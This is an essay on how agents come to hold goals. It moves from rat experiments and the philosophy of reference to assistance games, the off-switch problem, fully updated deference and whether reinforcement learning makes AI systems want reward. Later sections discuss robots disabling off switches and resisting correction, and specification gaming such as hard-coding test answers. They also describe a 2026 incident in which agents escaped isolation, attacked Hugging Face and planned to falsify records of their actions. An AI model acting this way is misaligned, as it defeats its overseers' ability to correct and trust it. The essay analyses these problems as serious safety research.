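Byrnes explains the difference between lever pressing and the salt experiment by dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that is mostly innate. The learning part includes a world model and a general estimate of how well things are going, which it bases on past experience and can apply to distant plans. It also makes more specific predictions, such as that a salty taste is coming. The innate part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules like "if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive, this is good". On Byrnes's account, the innate part gets information about the future only through the learning part's specific predictions, which fade quickly if a delay or distraction comes before the event.

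The salt lever appeared just before the salt was delivered, so the innate rule could take effect. By contrast, a rat that presses a lever for sugar-water still has to walk to the tray and open the flap before it can drink. Its brain contains a rule that drinking is good when thirsty and an expectation that the lever leads to sugar-water, but nothing connects the rule to the expectation while the rat is at the lever.

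An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983, which Byrnes describes in simplified form, tests this account. Rats lived for a time with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, while the other door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the door to the plain water. The researchers then made the rats short of salt, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. If the rats had pressed to get salt, the first group should have pressed more. Both groups pressed equally, though how much they pressed depended on their need for salt and how often they had tasted the salt water. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which left them generally motivated while a lever was within reach.

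Byrnes also offers another explanation of the salt experiment. The rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, tasted a little in their feed, and generalized from that. Something similar has happened in experiments on thirst, where rats needed no new experience if the sugar-water was weak enough to taste like ordinary water. Byrnes thinks this explanation is less likely for salt but worth testing. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified his own account, because some bodily reactions in people do seem to respond to distant prospects. For example, after gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach turn at the thought of it.

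In a 2020 post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes treated the salt experiment as a case of the genome installing a goal before the animal had ever needed it. He has since withdrawn the post, saying it contains many mistakes. His newer account supports the more limited claim that evolution can determine in advance how an animal will value a taste in a state it has never been in. On this account, the animal must still learn what predicts that taste, and it may not use the new value in its planning until it has tasted the substance again.

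Knowledge of a goal is therefore necessary for some motivated behaviour, but not all. A rat that presses a lever less because the pellets it earns have been linked with illness must represent the pellets, since nothing else connects the lever with the illness. A rat drawn to the salt lever must represent a taste, but it needs no plan for obtaining it and no memory of having enjoyed it. A well-practised habit may need no represented goal at all. In Dickinson and Nicholas's experiment, a need for salt increased lever pressing even in some rats that had only ever earned plain water by it, though anyone watching would have said they were pressing to get salt.

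## Whether an agent can pursue a goal it does not yet understand

The rats in the salt experiment already knew the taste that attracted them, but people often look for things they know far less about. A doctor may try to find whatever is making her patients ill, and the friend who orders whatever Williams's drinker is having does not know what she has ordered. If agents act on their goals only as they know them, it isn't obvious how anyone can look for something unknown.

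### Meno's paradox

Plato raised the difficulty in the *Meno*. Socrates has found fault with each of Meno's definitions of virtue, and Meno complains that talking to him is like touching a fish that numbs people. Socrates answers that he doesn't know what virtue is either, and suggests that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something he knows nothing about. If he did come across it, how would he know that it was what he was looking for? Socrates turns this into a dilemma:

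1. Nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he knows it already and has no need to.
2. Nobody can inquire into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about.

Socrates replies with a story he has heard from priests and poets, in which the soul is immortal and learned everything before this life, so what we call learning is remembering. He adds that Meno's argument would make us lazy, while the story makes us keen to search. But the story explains little unless the soul first learned these things without searching for them.

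Gail Fine, a historian of ancient philosophy, finds a better answer in what Socrates does next. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks one of Meno's slaves how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The slave suggests four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three feet, which gives nine. With Socrates's help, he finds that the sides must be as long as the first square's diagonal. According to *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fine thinks that true beliefs are enough for an inquiry, even without knowledge. The slave has some true beliefs, such as that a square has four equal sides.

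Fine and Terence Irwin suggest that an inquirer needs a description that fixes what he is looking for, a proposal that *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) calls very influential. The slave's description is "the side of a square of eight square feet". It also lets him recognize the answer, which Meno asked about, because he can work out the area for any length he thinks of and reject the wrong ones. Some descriptions provide no such test: "the heaviest stone on the floor of the Atlantic" picks out one stone, but a diver who found it could not tell that she had. An agent that holds a goal under a description therefore needs the description to pick out the right thing, and also needs some evidence about what fits it.

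### Water before chemistry

People can want something even if they describe it wrongly. They drank water and prayed for it long before anyone knew it was H₂O, and many believed it was one of four elements. In the 1970s, the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke explained how a word can refer to the right thing despite such mistakes.

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. This liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have had matching beliefs about what each called "water". Putnam held that the man on Earth nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double to XYZ. Each used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the samples around him, and the samples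 determined which liquid that was.

Kripke made a similar point about names in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. The name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, not Schmidt. On Kripke's account, someone names a person, and later speakers learn the name from earlier ones and intend to use it for the same person. A later speaker can want to meet Gödel even if what she believes about him is false.

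If the same is true of desires, then the two men in 1750 want different liquids, though they would walk to their wells in the same way. This supports Ockham's claim that people want the thing outside the mind, but it gives that thing no extra influence on what they do. It also leaves open what would satisfy them. If someone secretly gave the man on Earth a glass of XYZ, his thirst would go away. He would have what he wanted if he only wanted to stop being thirsty, but not if he wanted water.

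A causal link cannot determine what a word refers to without some help from a description. A speaker who points at a glass of water also points at a drink and at something transparent. His sample settles what "water" means only because he already intends the word for a kind of liquid. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, and it also arises for machines that learn from samples of human behaviour.

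### Wanting whatever is right

Some philosophers object to pursuing a goal only under a description. Michael Smith raised this objection in *The Moral Problem* (1994) against the desire to do whatever is right. Suppose a woman plans to vote for one party until a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for its rival. If she is a good person, she will normally then want to vote for the rival. Smith held that her new moral judgement is enough to explain her new motive, provided she is rational. His opponents held that a moral judgement motivates only people who also have some separate desire.

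Smith argued that this separate desire has to be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, because a desire for one party or policy would not survive her change of mind. But then she cares about justice, her friends and her children only because caring about them happens to be right. Smith thought that good people care about these things directly, and he called the indirect motive a fetish. He compared it to Bernard Williams's example of a man who can rescue only one of several people, one of whom is his wife. If the man needs to reflect that morality permits him to save her, he has, as Williams put it, "one thought too many".

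Hallvard Lillehammer replied in 1997 that the desire to do what is right can be admirable when a person's other concerns would lead them to do wrong. A father who learns that his son is a murderer may go to the police against all his other wishes, because he thinks it is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argued in 1999 that a good person can have this desire alongside more direct concerns. The desire might lead the voter to look into the rival party's policies, which she could then come to care about for their own sake. It is also useful to anyone who doesn't yet know what is right. A man who doesn't know whether it is wrong to eat animals has no direct concern for the correct answer, but he may still want to find it.

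Smith's objection is therefore strongest against someone who wants *only* to do what is right. A machine built to pursue whatever people want could likewise have only that one goal. Its designers may not mind, even if this would be a character flaw in a person, and they need it to keep that goal when it learns that it was wrong about what people want, as the voter does. But a father with a mistaken moral theory may still hesitate to harm his children because he loves them, whereas a machine with no other concerns has nothing to make it hesitate if it misunderstands the description of its goal.

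### Assistance games

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines of this kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists his three principles. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. This is an *indirect specification* of values, since the designers tell the machine how to find out what people want instead of writing it down. They hope to avoid the failures caused by a badly chosen objective.

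Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants, and only the human knows its value, though both players know how probable each value was at the start. At each step, both see the state of the world $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$. The same reward counts for both of them:

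$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The robot's aim never changes, but its idea of how to achieve that aim improves as it learns about $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this from copying a person's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that she wants coffee, but its designers don't want it to desire coffee for itself.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so that she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with no idea of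 her preference will conclude that she probably likes paperclips much better, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot will infer that she values the two kinds about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can learn from a single action by a person who acts as if alone. Suppose the delivery robot thinks it equally likely that a resident wants parcels at the front door only or doesn't mind which door it uses. It then sees her carry a parcel in through the front door. She would certainly do this if she wanted the front door, and would do it half the time if she didn't mind. The robot's probability that she wants the front door therefore rises to two thirds, and no higher even if she pursues her goal perfectly. She could resolve the remaining uncertainty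 by telling the robot what she wants.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) asks whether such a robot would let people turn it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her allow it or press the switch.

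Suppose it is about to rain and the delivery robot is considering opening a resident's garage to put her parcel inside. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to her being grateful, in which case the action is worth +10, and 0.3 to her resenting the intrusion, in which case it is worth −10. Assume she knows which is true and will answer truthfully if asked.

1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4$.
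2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
3. If it lets her decide, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and otherwise switches the robot off. The expected value is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$.

The robot should let her decide. Her choice protects it from the bad outcome at no cost to the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any beliefs about the value $U$ of the action, as long as the human chooses rationally. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

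$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}.$$

It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. This assumes that the resident always answers correctly. For when she doesn't, the last column of this table gives the rate of mistakes at which the robot would do equally well by ignoring her.

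| Probability that she wants the garage opened | Value of acting at once | Value of letting her decide | Advantage of letting her decide | Rate of mistakes that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only if the resident is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. If it is certain of what she wants and thinks there is any chance she will make a mistake, it acts without asking.

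Sometimes we don't want a robot to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underrates its knowledge is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more general model. If the human is not fully rational, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

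Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of human error can make asking a person worse than acting without asking. In one example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she is perfectly reliable, since there is a 90% chance she will approve the hotel, and its average value when she does is 45. If her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the value of asking falls to $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob does better to book without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. An error rate that high is not an extreme assumption, since Alice might mishear the question or deceive herself about what she likes.

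Rob still has a reason to listen to Alice, as long as it may overrule her. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, if the agent maximises expected utility and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly. But deferring to Alice also means doing what she says. Neth adds that some agents might not even want to listen. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome, or that doubt their ability to update correctly, may avoid evidence that could mislead them. Such doubts would be reasonable, because exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation.

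### After the machine has learned

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that another source of information could give it a reason to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. In the garage example, if the resident makes mistakes 5% of the time, letting her decide is worth 6.5. If the robot could learn the truth from her old messages without losing any value, keeping control would be worth 7, and more if it could then find something better to do than switch itself off.

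Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. He argues that a robot uncertain about its goal will defer to people only while they can tell it something useful. Once it has learned all it can, it will pursue its best estimate and resist correction, just like a robot with a fixed goal. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off even before then, so that it can finish learning and act.

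*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a record of an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates the argument with a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to switch it off, pointing out that it doesn't know the colour and that people left to themselves would make many things in that colour. The robot asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and goes on to fill the universe with red paperclips. It was uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips, so people could correct it only about the colour.

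Russell objects that nobody should build a robot that is certain of something so wrong. Its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, should leave room for every goal people might have. It would then act cautiously and ask permission while it still had relevant doubts. He sees no problem with letting it keep observing if there is no risk of harm, and if there were a risk, it would have a reason to ask first. Russell also thinks that a small error may not matter much, because a robot that achieves 99.9% of what is possible for people would probably still do far better than they could unaided.

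Yudkowsky replies that the robot can stop deferring before it is certain. It will stop when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and its average estimate of what people want may be disastrously wrong at that point. He thinks this would happen with any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to state.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree less about indirect specification itself. Russell compares it to computing a square root. It is hard to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but much easier to write down a method and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he objects that a mistake in the rule will remain, because the robot has no reason to let anyone change it. This objection is sound, since being uncertain about human preferences doesn't make the robot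 doubt the rule it uses to learn them. Designers may still find a good enough rule, but if they fail, they can't count on the robot to defer to them.

### When the prior or the reward is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one programming mistake has this effect. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then expects to gain either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, she loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she can expect a loss whatever she does.

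An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects more from carrying on than from stopping, even if it understands exactly what the human is telling it. A wrong prior can do the same harm. If the robot assigns zero probability to $\theta = 1$, no evidence will ever raise that probability, and it will think the risky action is always worth 2.

Carey then considers a robot with a switch that overrides its decisions. The human can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for being off makes a working robot shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have gained by carrying on, it has no reason to avoid the switch unless going around it brings even a slight advantage.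 Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check independently, in a system that has no incentive to remove it even when the rest of its code is wrong.

Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot can serve people better by sometimes disobeying them, because people make mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this independence is desirable. It is desirable if the robot's model of people is right, as in the case of the toddler, but people need an off switch most when the model is wrong. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward, but Neth argues that if people's signals can mislead, the robot's deference depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to specify.

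*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that whether a system accepts human control is logically independent of whether it benefits people overall. A system can obey every instruction to stop and still do harm, or ignore all instructions and still do good on average. The paper therefore treats keeping the off switch accessible as a separate value, not as an expected consequence of the machine's uncertainty. This answers Carey's objection better than a wider prior would, though engineers would still have to make the machine represent its switch correctly.

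### Who counts as people and what counts as wanting

A machine that pursues whatever people want has to represent that description correctly. To be uncertain about $\theta$, it needs a range of possible values for $\theta$ and an assumption about how each would show in behaviour. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If she values both friendship and honesty but has no common measure for them, a machine would be looking for an exact rate of exchange between them that doesn't exist. Allowing for incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, would partly meet this objection.

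What a person wants is also hard to define for a machine. If it is whatever activates the brain's reward centres, a machine could satisfy people by giving them heroin. If it is whatever their behaviour reveals, a writer who keeps deleting her drafts wants to write drafts and delete them. Neth points out that an assistant's proposals might change what a person prefers, which could give the assistant a reason to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Its designers would have to decide whether to count what she wants now or what she will want afterwards. If she lives with other people, the designers would also have to decide whose wants count and how to settle conflicts between them.

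Putnam's account of water suggests that examples could help give an agent a goal it does not yet understand. People could refer to water without a definition because they had samples of it, and a machine might similarly learn what wanting is from samples of people choosing, asking and complaining. But the qua problem applies here too, because every sample of a person getting what she wants may also be a sample of her saying yes, smiling, or pressing a button. The same problem arose with the delivery robot and its photograph, and Yudkowsky thinks engineers don't yet know how to direct a system to real paperclips instead of a webcam image of them.

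Carey describes how such a confusion could escape notice. A robot's model treats two actions as the same, though one is better, and the robot always performs the worse one. Whenever a person performs the better action, the robot classes it with the worse one and concludes that it predicted her perfectly. The delivery robot could similarly confuse what a resident wants with what makes her press "approve". If it has learned to pursue whatever makes her press the button, it may be quite uncertain about what that is and ask her many questions. But if she presses "approve" just to make it go away, it will count this as success. Telling it why she pressed the button will help only if it can represent the difference between that and real approval.

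## Whether training on reward makes an AI system want reward

A delivery robot that tries to get residents to press "approve" is pursuing the signal that trained it. Many writers on AI have expected capable systems to do the same, because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. That description fits the training algorithm, but showing that it also fits the trained system takes a further argument.

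### One step of training

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the aim of reinforcement learning for a language model as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response, $r(x, y)$ is the reward for that response, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the network, called its *parameters*. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Training searches for parameters that make the model's responses earn a high reward on average, and the formula puts no condition on what the network represents.

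The simplest algorithms for this use a *policy gradient*. The system takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$ and earns a reward $r$, and the algorithm then changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system gave to the action it took. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ lists how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as each parameter increases. The step size $\alpha$ determines how far the parameters move.

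Suppose the delivery robot has reached a door and can either ring the bell or leave the parcel on the step. Its network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{ring}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ring}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ring}}} + e^{z_{\text{leave}}}}.$$

The two scores are the parameters. Both start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5, and the step size is 1. The robot happens to ring the bell, the resident presses "approve", and the reward is 1.

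1. The gradient for the ringing score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. For the leaving score it is $-0.5$.
2. Multiplying by the reward and the step size changes nothing here, so the new scores are 0.5 and −0.5.
3. The probability of ringing is now $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

If the robot rings again and earns another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 0.82. A reward of 0 would have left the scores unchanged. Engineers usually subtract an average from the reward first, so that a below-average reward makes an action less likely.

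The robot does not need to represent reward for this step to work. The training program uses the reward as a multiplier in its arithmetic, and in this basic setup the network never receives it as an input. A robot with only two scores learns this way even though it could not represent reward or anything else.

It is still true that training pushes towards reward. Averaged over the actions the system might take, the update follows the direction in which expected reward rises fastest:

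$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Training alters the robot in ways that increase reward, but the robot itself just rings doorbells more often.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not normally produce *reward optimizers*, by which he means agents that would reliably rather get reward without completing their task than complete it without getting reward. He also argues that a reward function is a schedule for strengthening some kinds of behaviour in some kinds of situation, not a statement of how good different outcomes are.

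Turner's main example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. When the robot does this well, its network is presumably processing the rubbish, the bin and the movements of its arm, so the reward strengthens links among those. Suppose the robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Doing so would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no obvious reason to want that, because its history has given it dispositions to tidy up and none to press buttons.

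Turner sees no more reason to assume that the robot started out thinking about reward than about the color of the walls around it. Someone might object that it could have thought early on, "If I put this away, I will be rewarded", and that training could have strengthened this thought. Turner replies that a robot trained in a blue room could equally have thought, "If I put this away, the wall will be blue", yet nobody expects that robot to end up wanting blue walls.

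Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table with a value for every state of the world and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the state you are in now, and you would set off to get it. Turner points out that such methods must account for every state, however remote. A real robot will not explore in the way the proofs require, because it would soon destroy itself if it tried every action once.

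He also considers the argument that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so we should expect systems that want it. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue it. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward.

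*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar case in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Training rewards the system when the lamp is on, but a system that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press it as often as they can. The delay between the press and the reward is evidence that the reward comes from the lamp. But training evaluates only the system's behavior, so this evidence may have no effect on which goal the system acquires.

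Once an agent has some other goal, it may have a reason to leave the reward button alone. A robot that wants tidy rooms can predict that pressing the button repeatedly would turn it into a robot that wants to press buttons, which would leave the rooms untidy. Turner thinks this is why most people avoid becoming addicts. He allows that intelligent agents will probably care about reward to some extent, as some people do. He even guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This guess fits poorly with his thesis, although he says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

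In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not use a world model to plan. Engineers often train a language model on a great deal of text before they start giving it rewards, and Turner had already said in the original essay that he had not yet worked out how this changes the argument.

### Reward hacking

Recent AI systems often earn reward in ways their designers did not intend. For example, a system asked to write a program may find the tests the program must pass and write the expected answers into the code. People call this *reward hacking*, and some took it as evidence against Turner.

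Turner has since replied that the phrase covers two different things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used it both for systems that tamper with the reward itself and for systems that satisfy the letter of a specified objective by unintended means. The second is usually called *specification gaming*. Turner argues that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his thesis was not about.

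The reply is sound but limited. A policy gradient strengthens whatever earned the reward, so a system that passes once by writing in the answers becomes more likely to do so again. It may have learned only to make tests pass. But a system that wanted reward would also write in the answers, so we cannot tell from this behaviour which kind of system we have. Turner accepts that a system's written reasoning does not settle the question either. A model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in the texts it has read. It may also want reward as a means to something else.

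### The case for expecting reward-seeking

Turner's argument is weakest for agents that plan. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to predict the reward that would follow any series of actions, and a search program always picks the series with the highest predicted reward. If the robot correctly predicts that scanning labels in the van brings as much reward as delivering the parcels and is less likely to go wrong, it will start scanning in the van at once, even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. The agents that chose the delusion box, and so corrupted their own input, were planners of this kind.

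Even a planner's goal depends on what its predictor has learned. If every rewarded scan in training happened on a doorstep, the predictor may have learned to predict reward when a parcel is on a step, and it will then predict none for scanning in the van. Hubinger and colleagues note that training does not fully determine a learned model of the objective outside training conditions. A planner will therefore pursue the reward it predicts, which may differ from the reward it would actually get.

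Jacob Cannell objected in the comments on Turner's essay that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change it must also be able to foresee the reward, and that it would be strange for the agent to act only on the first prediction. Turner answered that people learned to be wary of vices long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain, because they noticed that giving in once makes giving in again more likely.

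Turner has acknowledged that language models raise another difficulty for his argument. He had reasoned that an agent would develop its main goals before it knew about reward, as children come to love their friends before they hear about dopamine. But a language model has read about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat before its reinforcement learning begins. If thoughts about reward already influence some of its actions, training can strengthen those thoughts. It has also read many stories in which clever machines are obsessed with reward, and it may come to behave like them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, however, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to side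 with the grader generally rose during such training, which is some evidence against his prediction.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on the essay that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour systems that choose actions this way. He thought people were weak evidence against this, because many things besides reward seem to shape what people want.

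Christiano's argument depends on training including cases where doing the task well doesn't earn reward. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries. At 95 houses, the resident approves exactly when the parcel is safe. At the other five, the resident is out and judges from a photograph, so she approves a parcel that looks neat on the step but not one safely hidden behind a bin. A robot that aims at safe parcels gets 95 approvals, and one that aims at approval gets 100. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought this would be typical of systems that learn from human feedback, because they can nearly always earn slightly more reward by working out what the human will reward.

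But training could also produce the extra five approvals by giving the robot a local habit of putting parcels in plain view at empty houses, which would not lead it to seek approval in any other way. Local habits become a less practical solution as the exceptions become more numerous and varied. Turner himself noted that if a system has very varied tasks, all of them might strengthen reward-directed thinking, whereas solving mazes strengthens only what helps with mazes.

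Working out what will be rewarded also takes effort. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can save a system this effort by giving it simpler goals that usually lead to a high score. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can learn the same thing with much less reasoning.

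Steven Byrnes raised the possibility that a system could settle on a goal early and then protect it. Early in training, completing the task and getting the reward may coincide, and the system may come to want either or both. If it comes to want to complete the task and then learns how training works, it may avoid situations that would teach it to care about reward. Christiano doubted that this would keep the system wanting to complete the task, unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Finnveden likewise thought Byrnes's story less plausible if small differences between reward and task completion keep turning up. Byrnes agreed with Finnveden, all else being equal, but replied that other features of the training method could favour one policy over another that earns slightly more reward.

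Turner is right that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes a system want reward. His argument is most convincing for a simple system that starts without a concept of reward and learns one task. The systems that people now worry about have learned about reward from text, can plan, and are trained on many tasks with imperfect graders. Whether training on reward makes these systems want it still seems to be an open question.

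### What seemed to motivate the agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides a test case. OpenAI was running many AI agents on cybersecurity exercises in which each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

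METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. Stealing answers seemed to matter less, and many agents were already confident that their exercise had no legitimate solution. Some were right, since the exercises' designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible. The investigators had other AI agents classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

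| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 of these agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

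Like Williams's drinker, the agents were acting on a mistaken belief, in their case about the scorer. They had worked out early how to produce the required proof without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent got its proof. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the proof they already had. Much of their work over the following days, including plans to falsify the records of what they had done, was directed at this imagined check.

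This is good evidence that a representation of the scorer guided what many of the agents did. They also wanted to pass in ways that would defeat the purpose of the exercise, such as by replacing the practice program with one that was easier to break into. The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that they wanted reward for its own sake. A score in an evaluation is a reward, in the sense used here, only if training uses it. Turner's definition also concerns a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. An agent with an impossible exercise never faces that choice, because it cannot complete the task. It may have wanted to complete the exercise and treated a pass as the closest available substitute.

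Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. An agent that wanted only its own score would have no reason to do this. However, several of these agents believed that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the proof too early, and one reasoned that its own utility might be "already near zero". They may have thought they had little to lose. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might also explain their behaviour.

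METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and warns that the AI agents it relied on made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. We therefore cannot tell from the incident whether the studied agents' interest in scores came from reward, from the texts they had read, or from their instructions, which warned them that they would fail if they used other methods.

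### Three ways to serve one objective

Suppose a system has a represented goal, searches for ways to achieve it, and behaves in training exactly as its specified objective requires. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen.

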